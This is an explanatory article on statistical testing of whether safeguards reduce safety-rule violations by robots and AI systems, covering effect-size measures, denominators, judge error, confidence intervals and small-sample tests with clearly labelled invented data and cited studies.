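# Statistical tests of whether reductions in safety violations hold across scenarios

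## What it means for a safety improvement to hold across scenarios

Evaluators use statistical tests to judge whether a change to a robot or AI system made it break a safety rule less often, or whether chance could explain the drop. They pick a set of scenarios, such as "carry a knife past a child", and run the system several times in each. Each run is a trial, and the violation rate is the share of trials in which the system broke the rule. They then repeat the trials with a safeguard in place, such as a filter on the robot's movements or a new training method, and compare the result with the baseline, the system without the safeguard.

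In *Your Model Already Knows*, for example, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested safety filters on a simulated robot arm, controlled by a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One filter records the obstacle's position at the start of a run, then adjusts any commanded movement that would bring the gripper into it. When obstacles stayed still, the arm hit one in about 82% of runs without the filter and about 21% with it, averaged over four suites of tasks and two obstacle positions. The rate fell in all eight combinations of suite and position.

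With moving obstacles, the same filter barely helped because it never updates the obstacle's position. The average collision rate fell from about 76% to 71%, and essentially all of that drop came from one suite, where the rate fell from 84.5% to 62%. In the other three suites, the rate changed by 1.5 points or less, and it increased in two of them.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The filter reduces collisions" can therefore mean several things, and a reader needs to know which of them the evidence is for:

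- The average claim: the violation rate fell, taking the tested scenarios together.
- The scenario-by-scenario claim: the rate fell in each tested scenario, or in most of them.
- The new-scenario claim: the rate would fall in scenarios of the same kind that nobody has tested yet.

The moving-obstacle results weakly support the claim that collisions fell on average, and hardly support the claim that they fell in every scenario. The still-obstacle results appear to support both claims, but each suite combines several tasks, so collisions could have risen in one task without showing in the suite's overall result. Anyone who expected the same improvement with moving obstacles, based on the still-obstacle results, would have been wrong. The evaluator has to decide whether a moving obstacle is "the same kind" of scenario before running the test, because that question can't be answered with statistics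 afterwards.

The invented numbers below make the differences easier to see. They describe a household robot in ten scenarios, each with 20 trials without a safeguard and 20 with it. Every "violation" label is treated as correct, although in practice the judge (the person, program or language model that labels the trials) makes mistakes.

| Scenario (invented data) | Violations without safeguard, of 20 | Violations with safeguard, of 20 | Change in rate, percentage points |
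|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry a knife past a child | 12 | 2 | −50 |
| 2. Pour boiling water beside a hand | 10 | 2 | −40 |
| 3. Lift a pan off a lit stove | 8 | 2 | −30 |
| 4. Hand over a pair of scissors | 6 | 2 | −20 |
| 5. Wipe a table around a candle | 5 | 2 | −15 |
| 6. Carry a glass past a dog | 4 | 2 | −10 |
| 7. Shut a drawer near fingers | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| 8. Put knives in a dishwasher | 2 | 2 | 0 |
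| 9. Stack plates on a high shelf | 0 | 1 | +5 |
| 10. Fold laundry beside a sleeping baby | 0 | 3 | +15 |
| All ten | 50 of 200 | 20 of 200 | −15 |

The calculation for the average claim pools the trials from all ten scenarios. The robot broke the rule in 50 of 200 trials without the safeguard (25%) and in 20 of 200 with it (10%). The list of scenarios is fixed, so the only uncertainty is that another 20 runs of each scenario would have produced somewhat different counts.

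The scenario-by-scenario claim requires ten separate comparisons. The observed rate fell in seven scenarios, stayed the same in one and rose in two. This tally is rough, because a difference of one violation in 20 trials is very weak evidence of either improvement or harm. That applies to both the drawer scenario, where violations fell from 3 to 2, and the plate scenario, where they rose from 0 to 1. The table supports a large improvement in the scenarios that started out worst, but not the claim that the safeguard helps everywhere.

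To test whether the improvement holds in new scenarios, evaluators must treat the scenario, rather than the trial, as the unit of evidence. They treat the ten scenarios as a sample from a larger population of household situations and account for how much the effect varies among them, here from a 50-point fall in the violation rate to a 15-point rise. Running each scenario 2,000 times would measure the ten rates almost exactly, but there would still be only ten scenarios. Evaluators sometimes fit a mixed model, a regression that estimates both the average effect and how much it varies across scenarios. None of this works if the evaluator chose the ten scenarios because the safeguard was likely to do well in them.

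The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes much the same distinction for tests of language models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains that benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. It says that evaluators must calculate the two differently, and that confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed test but not across the broader universe. The same reasoning applies to safety violations. A safeguard can clearly reduce violations on the ten scenarios in a test while its effect on other scenarios remains uncertain.

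Even the wider interval applies only to scenarios and conditions similar to those tested. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, the same policy succeeded in 0 of 8 runs from the same arrangements. No calculation on the first 20 runs could have predicted this. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cautions that many metrics in AI safety evaluations are proxies for the risk in question, and that good test results may not carry over to real use.

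### The size of a reduction

Evaluators state the size of a reduction in several ways, which can make the same counts seem modest or dramatic. The absolute reduction is the baseline rate minus the safeguarded rate, or 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. The relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the baseline rate, or 15/25 = 60%. The odds ratio is the odds of a violation (violations divided by non-violations) with the safeguard, divided by the odds without it, or (20/180) / (50/150) = 0.33. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and values below 1 favour the safeguard.

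A relative reduction doesn't show how common violations were to begin with. A fall from 25% to 10% and a fall from 0.25% to 0.10% are both 60% reductions, but the second prevents a hundredth as many violations over the same number of trials. Relative reductions are also unstable when counts are small. In the drawer scenario, one fewer violation is a 33% reduction. When the baseline count is zero, as in scenarios 9 and 10, the relative reduction is undefined, so an average of relative reductions would leave out the only two scenarios that got worse.

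The same problem appears in results from robot studies. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested a collision guard on simulated agents that follow written route instructions through buildings. The guard blocks a forward step when depth readings or the agent's own recent movements suggest it will end in a collision. In a simulator setting where obstacles stop the agent instead of letting it slide along them, the guard removed 83% of collision steps for the agent ETP-R1 and 97% for StreamVLN. The absolute reductions differed much more. ETP-R1 went from 18.1 collision steps per episode to 3.2, and StreamVLN from 201.5 to 6.8.

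Absolute reductions have the opposite weakness because they depend heavily on the baseline. The violation rate in the knife scenario could fall by 50 points because it began at 60%. The rate in the drawer scenario began at 15%, so it could not have fallen by more than 15 points however good the safeguard was. An absolute reduction measured on deliberately dangerous scenarios will therefore overstate what the same safeguard does in an ordinary kitchen, where most of a robot's actions carry little risk. It also doesn't show how often violations still occur. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters lowered a robot's collision rate relative to the unfiltered policy, but the versions that worked from camera images and language still had collision rates between 46% and 72% on the two collision-avoidance tasks.

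The odds ratio misleads mainly when people read it as a ratio of rates. In the invented data, the safeguarded rate is 0.40 times the baseline rate, but the odds ratio is 0.33, so reporting "67% fewer violations" would overstate a reduction of 60%. The gap between the two ratios is larger where violations are common and nearly disappears where they are rare. In the knife scenario, for example, the rate ratio is 0.17 and the odds ratio is 0.07. Odds ratios are popular because logistic regression, the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly, but the two rates themselves are better for a general reader.

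Confusing percentage points with percent is the most common mistake, and even careful researchers make it. Park and colleagues also built a filter that locates every object again at each step, and they report that with moving obstacles it outperforms one that locates them only once "by 43%, on average". Averaged over the four suites, the collision rate was 70.8% with the filter that locates objects once and 26.9% with the filter that updates at each step. That is a difference of about 44 percentage points but a relative reduction of 62%, so "43%" understates the improvement.

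All of these measures depend on the mix of scenarios. Without its three worst scenarios, the invented table would show 20 violations in 140 trials without the safeguard and 14 in 140 with it. The absolute reduction would shrink from 15 points to about 4, and the relative reduction from 60% to 30%. An evaluator who had tested only scenarios 8, 9 and 10 would have reported that the safeguard tripled violations, from 2 to 6. The measures also depend on what the evaluator counts. Pham and colleagues found that collision steps fell for all five agents, but collision events (unbroken runs of such steps) rose for three of them, because the guard broke one long press against a wall into several short contacts.

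### The vocabulary of testing

A significance test assesses whether chance could plausibly have produced the 15-point difference. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the safeguard makes no difference to the violation rate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. For 50 of 200 against 20 of 200, a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.00008. If the safeguard did nothing, a gap of 15 points or more, in either direction, would occur in about 8 of every 100,000 repetitions of the experiment. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

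The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, caused by sampling. For the difference between two rates, each from 200 trials, it is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives a reduction of between 7.7 and 22.3 points. The "95%" describes the method: if evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true reduction, provided the assumptions held.

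Both calculations assume that the 400 trials are independent. But the trials fall into ten clusters, one per scenario, and trials in the same cluster resemble one another. The assumption matters little when estimating the average over these ten scenarios, but it makes the evidence about new scenarios look much stronger than it is.

A false positive is a significant result for a safeguard that has no effect. With a cut-off of 0.05, a valid test produces a false positive in about 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that the test reaches significance when the safeguard has a real effect of a stated size. If the true rates were 25% and 10%, 200 trials on each side would give a power of about 98%. With 20 trials on each side, as in a single row of the table, the power would be below 25%, so an evaluator who tested one scenario would miss a real improvement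 of that size about three times in four.

Percentages are hard to interpret without the number of trials. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83%) and 11 of 17 (65%). Using a Bayesian analysis, which unlike a significance test assigns probabilities to hypotheses, they estimated an 11% chance that the lower-scoring policy was actually better. With the same percentages and ten times as many runs, equal performance was no longer plausible.

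The p-value of 0.00008 above does not mean that there is a 0.008% chance that the safeguard is useless, or that chance alone had a 0.008% probability of producing the result. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, call the second reading "completely backwards", since the calculation starts by assuming that chance alone was at work. A p-value also does not measure the size or importance of an effect, since with enough trials even a reduction of a tenth of a point will be statistically significant. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a safeguard has no effect, because a small experiment can easily miss a large effect.

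Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it together, including the assumption that nobody picked the analysis for its result. A very small p-value shows that the data fit badly with that set of assumptions, but not which one is wrong. The safeguard may work, or the evaluator may have tried six versions of the safeguard and reported the best.

Experienced researchers make these mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one survey of six false statements about a significant result, 80% of methodology instructors and about 90% of research psychologists got at least one wrong. People misread confidence intervals nearly as often. Only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that all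 six statements about an interval were false, and many people in such surveys wrongly believe that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Intervals do seem to reduce one error that matters a good deal for safety, which is taking a non-significant result to mean "no effect". Among Australian students, 39% of those shown significance tests made this error, against 13% of those shown intervals.

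## How violations are defined and counted

A violation rate depends on how evaluators define the rule, detect breaches of it, group detections into incidents, and choose a denominator, such as the number of trials. Each decision can change the size of a reported reduction, and some can turn it into an increase, even if the robot's behavior stays the same.

### From a rule to an incident

Safety rules for robots often concern order and timing. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines 20 such rules for simulated household robots in a formal language that can express "always", "until" and "eventually". One requirement is that a robot holding an object must keep it steady until it lets go. Applied literally, this misclassifies runs in two common cases. A run that ends while the robot is still holding the object properly counts as a violation because the release never comes. If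 the object instead slips out of the gripper and lands on the table, the slip can register as a release, and the run counts as safe. The paper therefore replaces the requirement with two rules, one requiring the object to stay fixed in the gripper and the other requiring every drop to be a real release. It also doesn't count a run as a violation just because it ended mid-grasp.

A monitoring program then checks each run against the rules using numerical thresholds. Huang and colleagues varied seven of these thresholds and compared the results with a human reviewer's verdicts. Six made no difference, but the seventh, which sets how long forbidden contact can last before the monitor records a violation, did. Agreement with the reviewer was 100% for limits up to the chosen value of 20 frames (one second) and fell to 75% at 40 frames. With any such limit, a safeguard that shortened contacts from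 just over the limit to just under it would seem to eliminate them.

One accident can also trigger the detector many times. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm on a pick-and-place task with deliberate faults, such as a slipping grip or outdated position data. A safety monitor running at 240 steps per second checked for violent collisions and blocks leaving the permitted workspace. It counted repeated detections as one incident until 15 steps (about a sixteenth of a second) had passed without another. In the condition that pushed the arm's targets furthest out of reach, a scripted planner produced 124 raw detections. Grouping reduced these to 2 incidents lasting 602 steps (about 2.5 seconds) in total.

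The number of incidents stayed at 2 when Joy varied the grouping window from 1 to 60 steps, so the choice of 15 did not affect this count. Joy does not state whether the 2 incidents came from one run or from all five runs in that condition, so a reader cannot turn them into a rate.

Grouping detections into incidents also affects how strong the evidence looks. If events occur independently at a steady rate, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, or about 11 (9%) for a count of 124 and about 1.4 (70%) for a count of 2. Testing the 124 detections as separate events would therefore greatly overstate the evidence from two incidents.

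No grouping window suits every case. A long window merges separate accidents, and a short one splits a single accident into several, as happened with the wall contacts in Pham and colleagues' study. Huang and colleagues avoid a fixed window by defining recovery for each rule, so the monitor counts another violation only after the robot has returned to an acceptable state. Even so, in the kitchen tasks, a robot that broke the collision rule at all broke it an average of 3 to 4.5 times per run. A safeguard can therefore reduce the number of violations much more than the number of runs with a violation, or the reverse.

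### Choosing a denominator

The same incidents produce different rates depending on what evaluators divide them by. Huang and colleagues define several measures, which fall into three groups:

- **Per trial:** the share of runs in which the robot broke at least one rule.
- **Per hazard met:** the number of violations divided by the number of "triggered events". A triggered event is an occasion when a rule starts to apply, such as the start of a grasp, and the robot then either keeps the rule or breaks it.
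- **By duration:** the time spent in violation, either as a share of the run or divided by the number of triggered events.

Per-trial rates are the easiest to understand, but they count a brief touch the same as a long series of collisions. They also rise with the length of the task, because a longer task gives the robot more chances to break a rule. On the benchmark's 50 kitchen tasks, the share of runs with a violation rose fivefold, from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest. Violations per hazard met rose about two and a half times, from about 0.03 to about 0.075. Time in violation per hazard met fell, because the longer runs contained so many more hazards. The same runs can therefore make longer tasks look more dangerous or less dangerous, depending on the measure.

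The choice matters just as much when evaluators compare two versions of a robot. Huang and colleagues tested one policy after three different training programmes. Between the least and most capable versions, task success rose from 17.8% to 54.7% and violations fell by 26%. Triggered events also fell by 26%, so the rate of violations per triggered event barely changed, staying between 0.049 and 0.055 for all three versions, with overlapping confidence intervals.

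The better-trained robot broke fewer rules while completing three times as many tasks, which benefits anyone standing nearby. It encountered fewer hazards, probably because it made fewer failed attempts and accidental contacts, but it did not handle each hazard more carefully. The 26% reduction in violations therefore does not support the claim that training taught the robot to behave more safely around hazards.

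The overall violation rate stayed flat even though the rates for some types of violation changed. Violations of the grasp-stability rules fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per hazard met, while violations of the containment rules, which cover spills and missed containers, rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Collisions and unsafe starts to an action made up 88% of all triggered events, so the overall rate mostly reflected their rates, which hardly changed.

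The rate of violations per hazard met is not always a probability, because a robot can break a rule several times after a single trigger. For the rule against touching clean items after raw food, the rate ranged from 1.15 to 1.96 violations per trigger. Tests designed for proportions can't be used on rates above one.

The other drawback is that a safeguard can change which hazards the robot meets. In the knife scenario from the invented data, violations fell from 12 of 20 trials to 2 of 20. Suppose the robot without the safeguard reached the child in all 20 trials, while the safeguarded robot stopped early in 16 and reached the child in only 4. The rate per trial fell from 60% to 10%, but the rate per hazard met fell only from 60% to 50%. Those 4 trials may also have been unusually difficult, with the safeguard failing to recognise the danger, so comparing them with all 20 baseline trials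 isn't a fair test of how carefully the robot moves. The per-trial comparison avoids this problem because the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance.

For cars on public roads, the usual denominator is miles driven, which measures exposure but says little about how many hazards each mile contained.

### When a robot is safe because it does nothing

A robot that never moves won't hit anything, so it gets a perfect score on most counts of violations. A safeguard that makes a robot freeze can therefore look like a great success. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, deal with this by scoring each run twice, once for whether the robot completed the task and once for whether it broke a safety rule. That gives four possible outcomes:

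| | No rule broken | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe success | Unsafe success |
| Task not completed | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |

They also record whether the arm ever touched an object relevant to the task, which they call engagement. The "vacuous-safe share" is the share of runs with no such contact.

Three policies not trained on the benchmark's tasks appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs but completed only 0% to 1.8% of the tasks. In between half and four-fifths of the apparently safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. When it did touch one, it broke a rule in 30% to 54% of runs.

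The overall violation rate is the engagement rate multiplied by the violation rate among engaged runs. For a policy called π0.5, this was about 41% × 54% = 22% before training on safe demonstrations and about 84% × 21% = 17.5% afterwards. The violation rate among engaged runs fell by more than half, but the overall rate fell by only about 5 points because the robot engaged about twice as often. For a related policy, π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% after the same kind of training, even though the robot broke rules less often once engaged. It engaged in nearly 96% of runs after training, so it had many more chances to break them.

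Safe success is a better headline measure for a robot meant to be useful, because neither a robot that doesn't move nor a reckless one can score well on it. After training, π0.5 completed 31.8% of its runs, 29.8% safely and 2% unsafely. The violation rate is still needed, because a robot could complete more tasks safely while also injuring more people in the runs it failed.

Other studies have also found low violation rates alongside low task success. In an exploratory test, Huang and colleagues added a long list of safety instructions to a robot's prompt. The violation rate fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but task success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on tasks with built-in hazards. The policy with the lowest rate of unsafe final states also completed the fewest tasks, about 11%, and the researchers suggest that it may rarely have got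 far enough to leave an object in a dangerous position. In Joy's experiment, one fault corrupted the written plans produced by a language model. The software rejected every corrupted plan and the arm never moved, so there were no violations and no successes in 15 runs. Stopping was a sensible response, but those runs provide no evidence that the robot moves safely.

### A case where "unsafe" means "moved"

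In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that safety training cut a robot policy's unsafe action rate from 98.92% to 9.67%. They took images from real robot recordings and used AI tools to add hazards, such as a knife near a hand or a powered appliance beside a full sink. They showed the policy, called WoG, one starting image and an instruction, then recorded the movement commands it produced. No real or simulated robot carried out the commands.

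The researchers counted a response as unsafe if any of the first six numbers in any command was larger than 0.01 in absolute value. Otherwise, it counted as a "no-op" (no operation). The label therefore depends on movement, whether or not that movement would hurt anyone. Moving the knife away from the hand would count as unsafe, just as moving it towards the hand would. WoG's commands contain seven numbers, and in this format the last one usually controls the gripper, so a command that only opened the gripper and dropped the knife would probably count as safe.

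The baseline figure of almost 99% is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every hazardous scene in which the original policy moved, and nobody knows in how many of those scenes it would have caused an injury. Most of the other twelve policies moved in 100% of the scenes on the same test.

Yin and colleagues trained WoG on 6,000 ordinary recordings and 6,000 generated hazardous clips, replacing the correct action in the hazardous clips with a no-op. The fall to 9.67% therefore shows that the policy learned to stay almost still in new scenes produced by the same process. This is useful because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous instruction, but it is not the same as a 90% reduction in harm.

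A policy that never moved would score 0% on this test, because every scene in it is hazardous. Yin and colleagues provide evidence that the trained policy still acts. On ordinary simulated tasks, its success rate fell only from 46.9% to 43.8% with one robot, and from 73.7% to 64.1% in one of the two test settings with another. But these tasks don't show how it treats harmless scenes that resemble the hazardous ones. In training, the hazardous images were edited and the safe ones weren't, so the policy might have learned partly to recognise signs of editing. Testing it on edited but harmless images, such as a knife with nobody nearby, would help to show whether it responds to the hazard or the editing. This would also measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, which is also a concern in research on hospital robots.

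### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a violation or report one that didn't happen. Two numbers describe these errors. The true positive rate is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe trials that it wrongly flags. If the true violation rate is p, the judge will flag on average

observed rate = (true positive rate × p) + (false positive rate × (1 − p)).

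Rearranging this gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose the judge in the invented data has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The observed violation rate of 25% without the safeguard becomes (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 23.5%, and the observed 10% with it becomes (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5.9%. The absolute reduction grows from 15 points to 17.6, and the relative reduction from 60% to 75%. The relative reduction changes more because half of the observed 10% was a fixed allowance for false alarms, which the safeguard could not reduce.

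The correction doesn't make the evidence stronger, because it divides both the difference and its standard error by 0.85, so their ratio stays the same. The standard error rises from 3.7 points to about 4.4, and would rise further if the evaluators had to estimate the judge's error rates from a small sample.

For a single scenario, the correction can give an impossible negative rate. In the plate-stacking scenario, it turns the observed baseline rate of 0 of 20 into −5.9%. This judge would wrongly flag 1 in 20 safe trials on average, so the rise from 0 to 1 violation in that scenario could easily be a judging error.

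If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, and flags real violations more often than safe trials, it will make a real reduction look smaller but won't create a false one on average. Unequal errors are a much bigger problem because they can create a false reduction. Suppose the true violation rate is 20% both with and without a safeguard. The judge from the example above would flag 22% of the baseline trials. Now suppose the safeguard slows the robot, which makes collisions gentler and harder to see, so the judge catches only half of them. It would flag 14% of the safeguarded trials, and the safeguard would appear to cut violations by more than a third even though it had no effect on the true rate.

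Unequal errors can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the safeguard lowers the true violation rate from 25% to 10% but makes the robot stop abruptly, and the judge misclassifies some of these stops as violations, which raises its false positive rate on safeguarded trials to 0.15. The judge would flag about 26% of baseline trials and 22.5% of safeguarded ones, so the measured reduction would be about 4 points instead of 15. Evaluators can only correct for this if they measure the judge's errors separately in each condition.

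### How accurate are real judges?

Luo and colleagues compared their automatic evaluators with human reviewers who watched videos of 240 runs without seeing the automatic results. The reviewers judged 95.8% of the runs that the evaluators flagged to be violations (the precision). The evaluators caught 98.8% of the violations that the reviewers found (the recall, or true positive rate).

These percentages imply that the evaluators correctly flagged 160 runs, wrongly flagged 7, missed 2 violations and correctly passed 71 runs. The false positive rate was therefore 7 out of 78, or 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 17%. Precision was still high because about two-thirds of the 240 runs contained a violation, but false alarms make up a larger share of flags when a safeguard makes violations rarer. If the same evaluators judged a robot that broke a rule in 10% of runs, they would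 flag about 18% of runs, and nearly half of those flags would be wrong.

Luo and colleagues published the agreement figures for each type of hazard but not for each policy or prompt, although unequal errors would most distort comparisons between policies or between prompts. They also warn that people watching a video can miss brief contacts, so the human labels are also imperfect.

A human reviewer for Huang and colleagues checked all 81 violations that the monitor had found in recordings of people operating the robots, plus 19 cases that it had passed, and agreed with the monitor every time. This is good evidence against false alarms in those recordings. It is much weaker evidence against missed violations, because even with no errors in 19 cases, the true share of passed cases that were violations could still be as high as about 15%. The monitor may also be less accurate on the robots'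 own runs, which may include clumsy movements that rarely occur when a person is in control.

Language models acting as judges often disagree with one another. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined 141 responses from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers. Three language models judged each response, using different versions of the instructions and repeated runs. Messing then estimated how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty in the overall safety score:

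| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Overall differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| Overall effect of the wording of the instructions | under 0.5% |

The three judge-related sources add up to about 73%. Adding more test questions does not reduce the largest of them, so an evaluator who relied on one judge could collect thousands of responses and get a very precise estimate of only how that judge scores responses. Messing projects that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would roughly halve the standard error compared with one of each, at nine times the cost.

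These figures measure disagreement between judges, not accuracy. Three judges could agree and all be wrong, and only checking their judgments against trusted labels would reveal this. The 43.8% applies to a single safety score, not to the difference between two scores. When the same judge scores both the baseline and the safeguarded system, the judge's general strictness or leniency partly cancels out in the difference. Its quirks about particular responses may not cancel, because the safeguard changes the responses.

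### Testing a rate with an imperfect judge

Evaluators often want to show that a failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a way to do this with a language-model judge that makes mistakes. People label a small sample of outputs to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates, and the judge then labels a much larger sample. The test converts the safety limit into the rate at which the judge would flag outputs if the true failure rate were at that limit, then makes this cut-off stricter to allow for uncertainty in both samples.

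With the judge from the invented example, a true violation rate of 10% would produce flags on 13.5% of trials, so the evaluator needs a flagged rate clearly below 13.5% to show that the true rate is below 10%. Suppose the judge labels 2,000 trials, and people have checked it on 100 real violations and 100 safe trials. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a system that is exactly at the limit, a simple calculation gives a cut-off of about 10.0% for the flagged rate. The cut-off would be about 12.2% if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so another 10,000 judge-labelled trials would help very little.

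The method works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the small sample as in the large one. Labels collected on the baseline system may not reflect the judge's error rates on a safeguarded system, for the reasons given above. A weak judge can also make the test less powerful than one that uses only the human labels.

Even accurate labels don't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) examine attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make an AI system break its rules succeed. They argue that two such rates are comparable only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and both validly measure what the researchers want to know about.

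Two rates are comparable only if they measure the same quantity, which depends on the number of attempts per test case. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, one attempt per case gives a success rate of 5%. If researchers make 20 attempts per case and count the case as a success when any attempt works, the rate is 64%. Both figures are correct, but comparing them would make two identical systems look very different. The same problem would arise if an evaluator ran a baseline robot 20 times per scenario and reported whether it ever broke a rule, but ran the safeguarded robot only once.

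Whether a comparison of violation rates is valid depends on the definition of a violation, the test cases and the judge. If two research teams define a harmful response differently, or choose test cases of different severity, their rates may differ even if the systems behave the same way. The comparison can also be biased when the same judge scores both systems, because the judge may make more mistakes on one system's style of response than on the other's.

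## Testing a reduction within one scenario

In the knife scenario from the invented data, violations fell from 12 in 20 trials to 2 in 20. Running so few trials is normal in robotics because someone has to reset the scene after every run. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10 to 60 trials per setting is usual. Some standard formulas fail at this size, so evaluators need intervals and tests that work with small counts.

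### A range for one violation rate

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of trials).

For 2 violations in 20 trials, this formula gives an interval from −3% to 23%. A violation rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. The formula puts a symmetric bell curve around the observed rate, but when that rate is near zero, the true rate can be much further above it than below it. The formula also estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, so a robot with no violations in 20 trials gets an interval from 0% to 0%.

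Wilson's interval avoids both problems by calculating a standard error from each possible true rate. It includes every true rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. If the true rate were 30%, for example, the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or 10.2 points. The observed rate of 10% is 20 points lower, or 1.95 standard errors, so the interval just includes 30%. The full interval for 2 in 20 is 3% to 30%.

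Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, which is how often it contains the true value. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the evaluator runs 20 trials. The textbook interval contains the true rate only 88% of the time, mainly because 12% of such experiments produce no violations. Wilson's interval contains it 96% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked coverage more generally. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95% coverage.

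Wilson's interval did well in these simulations, as did a Bayesian interval that treats all true rates as equally likely before the test. For 2 in 20, the Bayesian interval also runs from 3% to 30%. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. Here it runs from 1% to 32%.

Some robot studies already report Wilson intervals. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them for the safety rates of robot policies, with 200 runs per policy in each suite of tabletop tasks. With 200 runs, an unsafe rate of 15% has an interval of 11% to 21%, which is narrow enough to show that a policy is far from safe but too wide to distinguish two policies that differ by a few percentage points.

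### Comparing two small counts

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would split the violations at least as unevenly as the experiment did. In the knife scenario, 14 of the 40 trials were violations. If the safeguard makes no difference, those 14 could have fallen anywhere among the 40 trials. There are about 23.2 billion ways to place them, and about 25.5 million of those put two or fewer among the safeguarded trials, a probability of 0.0011. Doubling this to count equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.002.

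The table shows the same calculation for all ten scenarios. It also gives a 95% interval for each reduction, using Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. A negative reduction means more violations with the safeguard.

| Scenario (invented data) | Violations without, with | Fisher's p-value | Reduction and 95% interval, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knife past a child | 12, 2 | 0.002 | 50 (21 to 70) |
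| 2. Boiling water | 10, 2 | 0.014 | 40 (12 to 61) |
| 3. Pan off a stove | 8, 2 | 0.065 | 30 (3 to 53) |
| 4. Scissors | 6, 2 | 0.24 | 20 (−5 to 43) |
| 5. Table around a candle | 5, 2 | 0.41 | 15 (−9 to 38) |
| 6. Glass past a dog | 4, 2 | 0.66 | 10 (−13 to 33) |
| 7. Drawer near fingers | 3, 2 | 1.00 | 5 (−17 to 27) |
| 8. Knives in a dishwasher | 2, 2 | 1.00 | 0 (−21 to 21) |
| 9. Plates on a shelf | 0, 1 | 1.00 | −5 (−24 to 12) |
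| 10. Laundry beside a baby | 0, 3 | 0.23 | −15 (−36 to 4) |

Two of the ten results are significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off. Violations fell by two-thirds in the scissors scenario, but that reduction isn't significant.

Two rates can differ significantly even when their separate confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap does not replace a test. In the boiling-water scenario, the Wilson interval for the baseline rate starts just below 30% and the interval for the safeguarded rate ends just above 30%, so they overlap slightly, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.014. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) warn in *AnyRank* that comparing robots by their separate intervals tends to miss real differences and produces rankings with many ties.

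Fisher's test is conservative, and it can be very conservative when counts are small. If the true violation rate were 10% both with and without the safeguard, 20 trials on each side would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 1.2% of the time, not 5%. The test therefore also misses more real improvements than necessary. It is conservative partly because it holds the total number of violations fixed, although a repeat of the experiment would probably give a different total.

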